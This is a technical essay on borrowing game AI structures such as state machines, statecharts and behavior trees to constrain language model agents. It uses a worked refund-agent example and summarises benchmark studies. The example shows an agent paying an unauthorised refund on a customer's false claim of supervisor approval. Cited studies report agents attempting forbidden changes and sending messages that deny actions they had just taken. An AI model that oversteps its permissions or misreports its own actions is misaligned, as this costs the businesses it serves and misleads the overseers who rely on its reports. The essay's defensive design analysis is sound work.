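# Game AI Control Architectures as Templates for Constraining Language Model Agents

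## The control problem shared by game characters and language model agents

A control architecture is the part of a system that decides which action may run next. For decades, video game developers have built control architectures for their characters, and three designs are common. A finite state machine keeps a character in one of a fixed set of states and moves it between them along listed transitions. A behavior tree chooses among child behaviors based on whether each one has succeeded, has failed or is still running. Goal-oriented action planning uses a search algorithm to assemble a sequence of actions from their declared preconditions, effects and costs. In all three, a person writes the states, branches or actions in advance.

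Developers now put the same structures around language models that act through software tools. Kelley (2024) made an early case for this in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, arguing that language models fail in unexpected ways and need scaffolding, and that programmers of games and robots already knew how to build dependable systems out of simple parts. Kelley was mainly thinking of small models on phones and robots, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

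### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A language model agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets its output trigger tools, which might run a command, look up an order or pay out money. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each accepts, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result (often called the observation) to the prompt, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message and no tool call.

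A language model agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Each request resends the whole history, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

Very little of the code in a plain loop concerns the task, because the model picks the next tool, fills in its arguments and decides when the work is done. Orkin's *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* presents much the same freedom as the appeal of planning for game characters, who would decide "not only what to do, but how to do it." Anthropic's December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those in which predefined code paths direct the model. A state machine with a model working inside each state is a workflow by this definition, even if people still call it an agent.

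### What designers ask of a game character

A character's AI is meant to serve the player's experience rather than to win. *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013), the opening chapter of a handbook for game programmers, illustrates this with the original Warcraft. The game's scenario AI waited a fixed time and then created attacking units just outside the player's view. It kept creating them until the player's defenses had nearly collapsed, then stopped so that the player could win. This probably made for a better game than an opponent that did its best would have.

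Designers therefore want players to understand a character's behavior. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, writes that the shooter's enemies worked best when players could explain and predict their actions. A player should be able to work out that the small alien fled from a drawn sword and turned to fight once cornered. Dill warns that a character that reasons too hard will take actions that make sense only in light of its reasoning. The player cannot see that reasoning, so the actions look random or wrong. Even when a character changes its mind, as people often do, it tends to look like a bug.

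Developers need to predict the character too. Nobody gets one right at the first attempt, so they test it, fix the worst problem and test again, and any fix can break something elsewhere. Dill advises keeping the underlying algorithm simple enough that a programmer can hold it in mind and foresee the side effects. There is still a lot to tune. Isla counts about 115 behaviors, some 30 character types and perhaps three adjustable parameters per behavior, which makes 10,350 numbers to maintain. Bungie, the studio, reduced this work by letting each character type inherit every value that didn't need to change.

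Game AI also has to run fast. Halo 2's AI had to update at least 30 times a second, which left about 33 milliseconds to make decisions for every active character and to compute graphics and physics. This time limit mostly doesn't apply to language model agents, since a customer will wait a few seconds for an answer, although the cost of model calls also limits them.

Given these needs, designers often chose not to give characters full autonomy. Dill describes a tension between authorial control, the author's power to tune a character until it delivers the intended experience, and reactivity, the character's ability to respond to the moment. Machine learning would give up much of that control and require someone to write "fun" or "cool attitude" as a function to maximize. As of 2013, very few games had used it for their core AI. *Dude, where's my Warthog?*, Isla's talk on movement in the Halo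 games, describes a compromise in which characters act freely within a "playground" and the designer steers the battle by moving them between playgrounds.

Some developers wanted to give their characters more freedom. Orkin proposed planning largely to save programmers work, drawing on the example of No One Lives Forever 2, a spy game. Its characters typically had about 25 goals, each with a hard-coded sequence of steps. When the designers decided that characters should turn on the light before entering a dark room, or use a keypad before opening a door, the programmers had to revisit the code for every goal.

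Game characters and agents are controlled for different reasons, which affects how much agent developers can borrow from games. A game designer restrains a character to make it believable. A company restrains an agent because a wrong action can cost money or break a rule, and cannot be undone by reloading a saved game. The long use of these structures in games is good evidence that people can write, read and repair them at scale, but weak evidence that they make an agent safe.

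### A world built together with its characters

The larger difference is in the world around the character. The team that makes a game's characters also makes its doors, lights and weapons. Because the developers know what can turn up, a very simple description of the world is enough. In Halo 2, a character in a fight chooses where to stand from points that a designer placed on the map. It represents its surroundings as a flat list of potential targets, which Isla says leaves out elevators, machines and obstacles. Orkin's planner uses even less information. To plan how to kill an enemy, it needs one property for whether the target is dead, plus any preconditions of the actions it chooses, such as a loaded weapon. It does not need the character's health or location, or the target's identity.

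A closed world still allows limited surprises. In one of Orkin's examples, an unarmed character wants to kill an enemy, and a nearby mounted laser has its generator switched off. The planner sends the character to activate the generator, then to the laser to attack. No one wrote that sequence, but the developers placed the laser and the generator and declared what activating each one does. Players also surprise designers, but they use the controls and objects the game supplies.

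An agent usually works in a world that other people made for other purposes. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or hard-code a path. In programming, for instance, the task determines how many files need to change and how to change each one.

Customer service looks more like a game level, because the company knows its tools and its database, but the customer may write anything. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, analyzed the airline policy in τ²-bench, a standard test of customer service agents, and found that about two thirds of its requirements were procedural, such as getting the customer's consent or reading the record before changing it. Many such requirements concern what happened in the conversation. Code can compare a fare class with a list, but it has much more trouble establishing that "go on then" meant yes.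 Kang and colleagues criticize checks that search the dialogue for keywords because they break when a customer phrases things differently.

### What a structure can fix

A designer can separately fix the available actions, their order, and the test for whether the task is finished. A system may well fix one and leave the others to the model, in which case it offers less protection than its diagram suggests.

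Halo 2 limits the available actions through what Isla calls a style, a list of allowed and disallowed behaviors for a group of characters. A defensive style disallows charging and searching, and an aggressive one disallows self-preservation. Designers chose from a small library of styles approved by both the lead designer and the AI programmer, because a careless list could leave a character with nothing to do. The equivalent for a language model agent is the set of tools that the program will run. An agent without a refund tool cannot pay a refund, whatever text the model produces. However, a useful agent sometimes needs its dangerous tools.

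Order can be loose or strict. Halo 2 mostly used prioritized lists, in which the program runs the first behavior on the list that applies, and a higher entry can interrupt it later. Such a list sets a preference more than a sequence. Preconditions are stricter, since a planner that requires a loaded weapon for an attack will never plan an attack with an empty one. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on customer service agents, distinguishes simple prerequisites from ordered requirements. A program can often check a simple prerequisite when the agent proposes a guarded action, such as changing a booking. Ordered requirements also constrain the earlier dialogue and lookups, which a check on the final action does not cover.

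Each goal in Orkin's system specifies a condition on the world, and code checks that condition to determine whether the goal is finished. The plain agent loop has no such condition. Bolin's loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, so the model's closing message counts as completion. Anthropic notes that developers commonly add a maximum number of iterations, which limits the length of a run but doesn't test whether the work got done.

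A reliable test of whether a task is finished does not ensure that the agent followed the right steps in the right order. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and healthcare, and graded the outcome and the process separately. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the correct final state, but only 13.8% also met the process requirements. The difference, 55.5% of all runs, reached the correct state but broke a process requirement, for example by filing a payment dispute correctly without giving the customer a required notice. This grading was strict, because a run failed if the language model judging the conversations found any fault, however minor.

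A final state can be correct by luck. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports an airline run in which the agent explained that the ticket was non-refundable, then offered to cancel the reservation anyway, against policy. The conversation ended before the cancellation happened, so the database was still correct and the run received full marks on the benchmark.

### The refund agent

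An invented example will serve to compare the architectures. An online shop runs an agent with five tools:

- `verify_identity` compares the customer's details with the account and returns verified or not verified.
- `fetch_order` returns the items, the price and the delivery date.
- `check_eligibility` applies the shop's refund rules to an order and returns eligible or not eligible.
- `ask_supervisor` sends the case to a human, who approves or declines.
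- `issue_refund` pays the money.

The agent must never refund without authorisation. Authorisation means that `verify_identity` has succeeded for this customer and that, for this order, either `check_eligibility` has returned eligible or `ask_supervisor` has returned an approval. The shop puts this rule in the prompt, but the refund tool checks only that the order exists and that the amount is a valid number.

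Suppose that the shop uses a plain loop, and a customer wants money back for a pair of headphones.

1. The model calls `verify_identity`. Result: verified.
2. The model calls `fetch_order`. Result: headphones, €140, delivered 41 days ago.
3. The model calls `check_eligibility`. Result: not eligible, because the 30-day period is over.
4. The model tells the customer this. The customer replies that a supervisor approved the refund by phone yesterday.
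5. The model calls `issue_refund` for €140. Result: paid.
6. The model writes that the refund is on its way, and the loop ends.

The agent sent the money without calling `ask_supervisor`, and the model treated the customer's statement in the chat as the required approval. Nothing else in the system could have caught this mistake, because the loop runs any call the model requests and the tool accepts any well-formed call.

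Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such tools policy-permissive and the resulting failures silent. On airline tasks with gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of observed failures left the database in a wrong state without causing a tool error. The later gpt-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes. Coded checks in front of its tools blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, because one of the four checks had been very imprecise with the smaller model.

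The trace shows what can happen, but it is probably not typical. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four mid-sized open-weight models in a simulated bank whose action tools always succeed, so a forbidden call takes effect. The plain loop never broke the rule in the 144 episodes that depended on an explicit order rule, such as checking identity before disclosing account details. Across all the setups that Huyut compared, the most frequent error was processing a credit withdrawal that the rules did not permit, often because the model had miscounted the days since signing. This error occurred in 154 of 3,120 episodes.

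Current models, then, seldom skip a step that the prompt spells out, but they do misjudge the facts on which a permission depends. The refund trace goes wrong at such a point, because the model has to judge what counts as an approval. Huyut's customers were at worst impatient, not dishonest, so the experiment does not measure how often a false claim like the one in step 4 would succeed. It does suggest that reading the chat is a poor way to find out, since in 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent's message denied the action it had just carried out.

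Removing `issue_refund` from the tool list would have prevented the payment in step 5, but it would also have blocked every legitimate refund. A fixed order of steps could have kept the tool locked until the program itself recorded an eligible result or a supervisor's approval, so the customer's claim would not have unlocked it. A finish test that compared payments with recorded approvals would also have caught the error, but only after the refund had been paid.

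## Finite state machines, and language models that work inside them

A finite state machine (FSM) could have kept the refund tool locked until the program recorded an approval. Games use FSMs for characters whose behavior falls into a few clear modes. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models a typical enemy from the Call of Duty shooting games with five states: idle, alert, engaged, retreat and death. The player moves the enemy between states by, for example, making a noise or keeping up fire.

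### The refund agent as a transition table

An FSM that acts as well as changing state has these parts:

- *S*, a finite set of states, one of which (*s*₀) is the starting state
- *Σ*, the inputs it can receive
- *Γ*, the outputs it can produce
- *δ*, the transition function, which takes the current state and an input and returns the next state (δ: S × Σ → S)
- *ω*, the output function, which determines what the machine does in each state
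- *F*, the final states, in which it stops

Because δ is a function, the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The state is the machine's only memory. An enemy in the alert state behaves the same way whether it heard footsteps or a gunshot, unless the designer creates a separate alert state for each sound.

For the refund agent, the states are stages of the conversation and the outputs are messages and tool calls. The inputs are results of tool calls, except in the Explain state, where the input is a label that the model gives to the customer's reply.

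| State | What happens there | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The model asks for the customer's details and the program calls `verify_identity` | verified | Find order |
| | | not verified | Identify |
| Find order | The model works out which order the customer means and the program calls `fetch_order` | found | Check rules |
| | | not found | Find order |
| Check rules | The program calls `check_eligibility` | eligible | Pay |
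| | | not eligible | Explain |
| Explain | The model gives the reason and labels the customer's reply | accepts | Close |
| | | disputes | Supervisor |
| Supervisor | The program calls `ask_supervisor` | approved | Pay |
| | | declined | Close |
| Pay | The program calls `issue_refund` | paid or failed | Close |
| Close | The model writes a closing message | none | (final state) |

The model still generates all the dialogue, but it cannot call `issue_refund`. Only the Pay state contains that call, and only two transitions lead to Pay. One requires an eligible result, and the other requires a supervisor's approval. Both start from states that the program reaches only after a successful identity check. Anyone can confirm this by tracing the transitions in the table back from Pay.

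In the headphones case, Check rules leads to Explain, where the customer claims to have a supervisor's approval. The model can label this reply "accepts" or "disputes", and neither label leads to Pay. If it picks "disputes", the case goes to a human supervisor, who can confirm or deny the claim. If it wrongly picks "accepts", the case closes without an unauthorised payment, but the customer may lose a refund they were owed.

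This protection works only if the program carries the order number from Check rules to Pay, a detail the table doesn't show. If the model filled in the arguments of `issue_refund`, it could get one order approved and refund another.

The table also has a flaw, since a customer who keeps giving wrong details stays in Identify forever. A pure FSM could count attempts only with a separate state for each one, so programmers usually add variables, such as a counter, and conditions on those variables, called guards. The result is an extended finite state machine. *HEXIS* (2026), which describes how to turn written instructions for agents into such machines, gives every loop a counter with a limit and an exit. The transitions out of each state form an ordered list, and the program takes the first one whose guard is true. The last guard is always true, so there is always a next step.

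### Why large machines become hard to maintain

A machine with n states has n(n − 1) possible transitions between distinct states, so ten states allow 90 and twenty allow 380. The refund agent uses 9 of its 42. Most machines use only a small share, but the designer still has to decide which transitions to leave out. Peng and colleagues have a language model write state machines for fictional characters without specifying every pair. Each of the n states gets a default condition, and only the k transitions that the character's profile mentions override it, so the work grows with n + k instead of n².

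The trouble usually starts with new requirements. Suppose the shop decides that customers may ask for a human at any point before payment. The designer must add a transition from each of five states. Letting customers cancel too takes five more transitions, and any state added later will need both. Orkin's colleagues had the same problem when they had to make their characters turn on the lights.

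Independent features are worse, because a flat machine needs a state for every combination. For example, a fraud check that runs alongside the conversation might be not started, running, cleared or flagged, and the payment service might be up or down. The conversation's seven stages then become 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 states, with 3,080 possible transitions.

In his 2007 personal account, *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel recalls meeting this problem in the early 1980s as a consultant on the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft. The engineers had described the aircraft's behavior in two volumes of 900 to 1,000 pages each. Harel would ask what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button and get an answer from one volume. He would then ask whether that was true even with a missile locked on a ground target, and the other volume would give an exception. By the eighth or ninth question, even the air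 force often had no answer. The engineers thought in states and transitions, but Harel saw that a single flat diagram of the whole system would be "spaghetti of the worst kind."

The usual remedy is a hierarchical machine, or statechart, which Harel (1987) introduced in *Statecharts*. States can contain other states, and a transition that leaves the outer state applies to everything inside it. For the refund agent, the designer would draw a box around the five states before Pay and a single "asks for a human" arrow leaving the box. The arrow would also apply to any state added to the box later. Harel's main example is a digital wristwatch, where one such arrow replaces nine in the mode for setting the time and date.

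A statechart can also have parallel parts, each with its own current state, so the designer of the refund agent would draw 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 states instead of 56. A transition can lead back to whichever inner state was last active, so after a human steps in, the conversation can resume where it stopped.

A nested diagram contradicts itself if an inner state and the box around it have arrows for the same event that lead to different places. The contradiction is harder to spot than in a flat diagram because the two arrows may be drawn far apart.

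Developers who use statecharts must still foresee what can happen. Terlson (2025) recommends statecharts for language model agents in the talk *Building Multi-Agent Systems with Finite State Machines*, but acknowledges that thousands of distinct situations cannot each have a state. If an event arrives that nobody modeled, Terlson's machines stay in their current state and log the event for someone to fix. This is safe, but it leaves the customer stuck in the meantime. In return for this planning, the developer gets a structure that software can analyze. A testing tool can generate paths through the machine and check that the tests cover every transition, which nobody can do with a plain agent loop.

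### StateFlow

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, set out a version of the idea that later systems have built on. At the time, the common approach was ReAct, in which a single prompt shows the model worked examples of alternating thoughts and actions, and the model then has to work out for itself how far it has got. Wu and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a model always to judge its own progress correctly, so they moved that job into a state machine with six components:

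- the **states**, which are stages of the task
- the **initial state**
- the **final states**
- the **outputs**, meaning every message that a run can produce, whether a prompt, a model's response or the result of a tool call
- the **output functions**, each of which reads the history of messages and adds one to it, by calling a model with instructions specific to the state, calling a tool or inserting a fixed text
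- the **transition function**, which reads the current state and the history and returns the next state

StateFlow's transition function departs from the textbook definition. A normal FSM's transition function takes the current state and one input from a finite set, while StateFlow's takes the current state and everything written so far (δ: S × Γ* → S, where Γ* is the set of possible histories). The state is therefore no longer the only memory. Because there are infinitely many possible histories, a table can't list every case, so the transition function has to be code that reads text.

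A run goes as follows:

1. The program puts the task in the history and enters the initial state.
2. It runs that state's output functions in order and appends each result to the history.
3. It applies the transition function to get the next state.
4. If that state is final, or the run has reached a maximum number of transitions, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The transition function can use string matching, for instance by checking whether the last message contains "Error". If the text varies too much for this, the program can prompt a model with a question about it, such as whether the problem is solved.

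String matching takes very little code. In *StateFlow*, a tutorial for the agent-building framework AG2, one agent writes a program and another runs it. If the result is exactly "exitcode: 1", the transition function returns to the first agent, and otherwise it moves on. This is only an illustration, but it shows a typical weakness. The rule always gives the same answer for the same text, but that answer is sometimes wrong. For example, a program that failed with exit code 2 would count as a success.

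#### The SQL machine

The most detailed experiment used InterCode SQL, a set of 1,034 questions that an agent answers by sending commands to a database, with at most ten rounds. Wu and colleagues started from an example in the standard ReAct prompt. The question asks for the names and grades of all high school students. The example begins with a query to a table called "high_schoolers", which fails because no such table exists. It then lists the tables, inspects one called "highschooler" and writes a correct query. It would clearly be better to look at the tables first, so Wu and colleagues designed six states around that order:

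- **Init:** The program lists the tables without calling the model.
- **Observe:** The model asks for a description of a table that looks relevant.
- **Solve:** The model writes a query.
- **Verify:** The model compares the output with the question, then either submits the answer or revises the query.
- **Error:** The model reads an error message and tries something else.
- **End:** The run is over.

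A command that fails in any of the four middle states leads to Error. From Solve, Verify or Error, a successful request to describe a table leads to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify. A successful submission leads to End.

These rules are all code, but the model can influence the route by the type of command it writes. In Verify, it can send the run back to Solve with a command to view another table. It also decides when an answer is good enough to submit. If it misreads the question and accepts the wrong columns, the transition rules won't detect the mistake.

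#### What the SQL experiment found

Wu and colleagues compared StateFlow with ReAct and with Plan & Solve, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out. They also rewrote the ReAct prompt so that its examples began by listing the tables. The costs below are for the whole benchmark.

| Method | GPT-3.5 success | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-4 success | GPT-4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan & Solve | 47.7% | $2.38 | 56.2% | $44.70 |
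| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.73 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct, rewritten prompt | 57.7% | $18.05 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5, StateFlow gained 13 points over ReAct, but the rewritten prompt alone gained 7. So about half of the improvement came from describing the workflow better, which a developer can do without a state machine. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did slightly worse than the original, but StateFlow still gained 9 points over the original.

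It isn't clear which part of StateFlow produced the rest, because the comparison changes three things at once. The machine fixes the first command, gives the model shorter and more specific instructions in each state, and uses code to choose the transitions.

The savings come simply from shorter prompts. The ReAct prompt is 2,043 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and is resent with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction is about 400 tokens. A state machine with long instructions in every state would save much less.

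StateFlow helped most on difficult questions. With GPT-3.5, it answered 36.7% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 19.9% for the rewritten prompt. On medium-difficulty questions, the rewritten prompt did better, answering 66.1% correctly compared with StateFlow's 62.9%.

Wu and colleagues also removed one state at a time from the GPT-3.5 version. Success fell from 63.7% to 57.8% without Observe and to 58.8% without Error. Removing Verify, the state in which the model checks its own work, had the smallest effect, lowering success to 62.3%. When they removed Observe or Verify, they left an instruction in the Solve prompt that did part of the same job, so those two drops measure the value of giving a step its own state more than the value of the step itself.

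On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, StateFlow with GPT-3.5 succeeded in 83.3% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for ReAct. The states also helped with debugging. Of 21 failed runs, 15 ended in the state for finding and picking up an object. Splitting this and other broad states into narrower ones raised success to 88.8% and lowered the cost by 15%, although performance on tasks with two objects fell slightly.

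The models in these experiments date from November 2023, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The comparison with a rewritten prompt remains more useful, because anyone who claims that a state machine helps should show that it outperforms a prompt describing the same workflow.

### When the model picks the next state

Suppose the supervisor in the refund agent answered in free text, for example "fine if it's their first time", and the model then chose between Pay and Close. The transition table would look the same, but whether the shop paid would now depend on the model correctly interpreting the answer and determining whether this was the customer's first refund.

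The list of transitions still prevented the model from going from Identify to Pay, whatever the customer wrote. Its only possible mistake was to choose the wrong permitted transition. This suggests letting the model choose the next state when every listed destination is acceptable, as in Explain, and keeping the choice in code when any of them is dangerous.

Current systems differ in how much of the choice they give to the model. At one end, code alone makes the choice. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates whole software projects into another programming language. It has eight agent roles, and a state machine decides which agent runs next and when the work is finished, so an agent cannot end the run by writing "the migration is complete". However, the state machine relies partly on the agents' reports, and Habibi and colleagues point out that processing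 a mistaken report by fixed rules doesn't make it correct.

One response is to accept only evidence that the agent cannot produce just by saying something. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the state machine for agents with real tools marks a step as done only when it receives a "receipt", a tool call whose product carries the current work order number. The agent cannot complete a step by saying it is done or by showing an old receipt again. Similarly, the refund agent's Supervisor state accepts only the return value of `ask_supervisor` as evidence.

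Other systems give the model a narrow question and use code to select the next state. A "judge" state in *HEXIS* must write one label from a fixed set, and guards then map the label to the next state. In Peng and colleagues' system, transition functions send a model yes/no questions about the scene. Both designs limit the model to narrow judgments that a developer can log and test separately.

The model may also choose the next state itself. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026) builds this into a programming language called Jac, in which the program lists the possible next steps and the model selects one. Terlson gives a planning model a set of tools that only request events. Guards then determine whether each event is valid and where it leads, so an invalid request has no effect.

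At the other end, the machine exists only in the prompt. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) gives a model playing a real-time strategy game a description of states such as "aggressive" and the conditions for changing between them. The model imitates a state machine, but no code enforces its states or transitions. In tests on simple machines for Mario and the Call of Duty enemy, Peng and colleagues found that models given only a prompt often confused states or invented transitions. The newer models in Huyut's simulated bank followed explicit rules about order without help, so this weakness may be shrinking.

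### SHERPA

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that lets the designer have code choose some transitions and a model choose others. It uses hierarchical state machines and stores the run's history and intermediate results in a record called the belief. At each step, a component called the policy chooses the next event.

A policy can be a fixed rule or a model. In a software class design task, for example, a rule could send the run back a step whenever the design contains an abstract class (a template for other classes) that no other class uses. If the policy is a model, the program sends it a description of the current state, the recent history and the available transitions, and asks it to select a transition. If only one is available, the program takes it without calling the model.

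Guards can remove a transition from the list before the model is given the list. In SHERPA, a guard is either a logical expression that the program evaluates on the belief, or a named action, which may call a model. A guard that calls a model is only as reliable as that model, even though it looks the same in the diagram as any other guard. For the refund agent, the guard on Pay should be an expression such as "eligible or approved", computed from recorded tool results.

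One of the machines answers questions about a scene, such as how many metal objects there would be without the spheres. The model first decides whether the question is a counting question. If so, the run moves to a state where the model lists the matching objects and ordinary code counts them. Because the model's decision determines the transition, a counting question that it misclassifies never reaches the counting code.

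Chen and colleagues tested five models on three tasks: writing short programs, naming the classes in a software design, and answering questions about scenes. The state machine beat direct prompting in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, tied in one and did slightly worse in two. Both losses were with GPT-4o, whose score on the scene questions fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest open model in the test, improved from 70.0% to 75.3% on the same questions.

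Chen and colleagues report average gains of 3.25 points for programming and 2.56 for scene questions, but these averages include only the models that improved. Over all five models, the gains are about 2.4 and 1.1 points. The 6.58-point gain on class names does include all five. Chen and colleagues attribute this larger gain to an established method that human designers use for the task, which the machine could copy. They also warn that they developed the machines with small models, which may have biased the results against the large ones.

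The layout of a machine strongly affected how many model calls it needed. A programming machine that wrote its tests once and kept them needed about half as many calls as one that wrote new tests every time a program failed, and it did about as well. None of the three tasks involved a tool that could do harm, so the experiment measured the quality of answers and gives little evidence about how safe it is to let a model choose transitions.

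### MarkovSim

In a more recent example from engineering, *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure responds to loads by dividing it into many small pieces. An expert may need dozens of operations to build even a simple simulation, and nobody knows in advance how many attempts each step will take.

The agent first writes a plan and gets it approved. It then moves through a small state machine for each step. In Generation, it writes a script for the simulation software. In Verification, it runs the script on a temporary copy and checks both that the software accepted it and that the result makes physical sense. If a check fails, the agent goes to Refinement to revise the script, then returns to Verification. It can also go from Verification to a state in which it asks a human engineer. The model ends each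 state by calling the `transition` tool with the name of the next state, and the program checks that name against the allowed ones.

The states also determine what the model reads, which they never did in games. StateFlow kept adding to one long history, but MarkovSim discards the conversation each time it enters Generation, Verification or Refinement and starts a new one from the current step of the plan and an inventory of the simulation so far. Earlier attempts remain on disk, where the agent can look them up.

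Each new conversation began with about 11,000 tokens, and none exceeded 55,000, even in runs with over 1,000 model calls. Because the size of each request is bounded, the total data sent grows linearly with the number of calls, rather than quadratically as in the plain loop.

Lei and colleagues ran six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. The agent went through 134 rounds of refinement, and 117 of them fixed a problem within the step where it arose.

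The two failures happened without any illegal transition. In one run, two steps used different units. Each step passed its own checks, so the conflict appeared only when the agent extracted the results, and the agent damaged the simulation when it tried to fix it. In the other, the agent reported a stress with the right size but the wrong sign, and neither its own checks nor the reviewer caught the error. The program could confirm that the agent was allowed to leave Verification, but it could not confirm that the verification was good enough.

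In these runs, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as the reviewer in place of a human engineer. It examined the work 134 times (by coincidence the same number as the refinements) and asked for corrections 27 times, so the 16 successes are partly due to its reviews. Lei and colleagues did not run the same problems without the state machine, so it is unknown how many Sonnet 4.5 would have solved in a plain loop.

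## How behavior trees run

A state machine reacts only to the inputs that its current state lists. If the customer's identity check expires while the refund agent is waiting for a supervisor, the state machine won't respond unless the designer added a transition for that case. A behavior tree avoids this problem because the program goes back to the top of the tree for every decision and rechecks the conditions on the way down.

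### Ticks and return values

The program runs a tree by sending it ticks at a regular rate. A tick starts at the root and passes down towards the leaves. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, set out the usual rules. Every node that receives a tick immediately returns one of three values to its parent:

- Success, if it has achieved its goal
- Failure, if it cannot achieve its goal
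- Running, if it is still working

A slow action doesn't block the tree, because it immediately returns Running and continues in the background. The program can tick the tree again while the action runs.

The leaves are actions and conditions. An action does something, such as calling a tool. A condition tests something and returns Success or Failure, but never Running. The inner nodes decide which of their children receive the tick, and there are four common types:

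```
sequence(children):
    for each child, in order:
        status = tick(child)
        if status is not Success: return status
    return Success

fallback(children):
    for each child, in order:
        status = tick(child)
        if status is not Failure: return status
    return Failure

parallel(N children, M):
    tick all children
    if at least M returned Success: return Success
    if more than N - M returned Failure: return Failure
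    return Running

retry(child, limit):              (an example of a decorator)
    if failures = limit: return Failure
    status = tick(child)
    if status is Failure:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures < limit: return Running
    return status
```

A sequence works like "and": it succeeds only if every child succeeds. A fallback, which many game developers call a selector, works like "or" and tries each child until one succeeds. A parallel node succeeds if M of its children succeed and fails once that is no longer possible. A decorator has one child, and the designer can write any rule for changing the child's result or withholding its tick. The retry decorator above limits how many attempts its child gets and keeps its count of failures from one tick to the next.

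### The refund agent as a tree

In the tree below, each node's children are indented beneath it in the order they receive ticks. The shop treats an identity check as valid for 15 minutes.

```
Fallback
    Condition: refund already paid?
    Sequence
        Fallback
            Condition: identity check still valid?
            Retry, limit 3
                Action: verify identity
        Fallback
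            Condition: order on record?
            Retry, limit 3
                Action: find order
        Fallback
            Condition: authorisation on record for this order?
            Action: check eligibility
            Action: ask supervisor
        Action: issue refund
    Action: explain refusal
```

Most of the tree consists of small fallbacks, each of which pairs a condition with the actions that can make it true. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend this pattern because the diagram then shows when a step counts as done. As in the state machine, only tool results count as evidence, and the conditions check the program's records of them. The program stops ticking when the root returns Success or Failure. If the customer writes again and the ticks resume, the first condition prevents a second payment.

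The next table follows the headphones case through three ticks, with other ticks in between. A dash means that the node received no tick.

| Node | Tick 1: the conversation starts | Tick 2: the case goes to a supervisor | Tick 3: the identity check has expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund already paid? | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Identity check still valid? | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Verify identity | Running | – | Running |
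| Order on record? | – | Success | – |
| Authorisation on record? | – | Failure | – |
| Check eligibility | – | Failure | – |
| Ask supervisor | – | Running | – |
| Issue refund | – | – | – |
| Explain refusal | – | – | – |
| Root | Running | Running | Running |

On the first tick, the model asks for the customer's details, and the Running status ends the tick there. By the second tick, the customer has passed the check and the program has found the order. The headphones are outside the refund period, so Check eligibility fails and the fallback moves on to the supervisor.

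On the third tick, a condition that was true has become false. The tick goes to Verify identity and never reaches Ask supervisor, so the program withdraws the request. This is called preemption. The tree needs no arrow from the supervisor step back to the identity step. In Colledanchise and Ögren's example, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball out of its gripper and throws it on the floor. The condition "ball close" becomes false, and the robot heads for the ball instead of the bin.

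Preemption only helps with actions that can stop partway. A payment can't be interrupted, so every condition that protects it has to come before it in the tree.

### Nodes that remember their progress

The sequence and fallback above start again from their first child on every tick. Many libraries also offer versions with memory, in which a sequence skips the children that have already succeeded and a fallback skips those that have already failed. The memory clears when the node itself returns Success or Failure.

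The refund tree would benefit from memory in one place, the authorisation fallback. Without it, the fallback runs Check eligibility again on every tick while the supervisor considers the case. At one tick per second, a ten-minute wait would mean 600 identical tool calls instead of one.

The main sequence should not have memory, because it would skip the identity check once the customer had passed it. The third tick would then go straight to Ask supervisor, and if the supervisor approved, the agent would pay even though the identity check had expired. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) lists this loss of reactivity as a weakness of nodes with memory. A designer should use such nodes only for results that won't change while the node is running.

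Some implementations leave out the Running status and let each action finish before anything else happens. Colledanchise and Ögren point out that such a tree behaves as if all its nodes had memory. It can't interrupt an action once it has started, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons for using a behavior tree.

### Halo 2

In *Extending Behavior Trees*, game developer Ben Weber (2017) credits Isla's 2005 talk on Halo 2 with first presenting behavior trees as a way of writing game AI. Isla began with a diagram like one a game designer might draw, in which arrows connect a few modes such as idle, search and combat. The diagram was useful for thinking but too vague to program, because it did not specify when to follow each arrow. For example, a character might choose to give up a search, but it would have to leave combat if its target stepped behind an obstacle.

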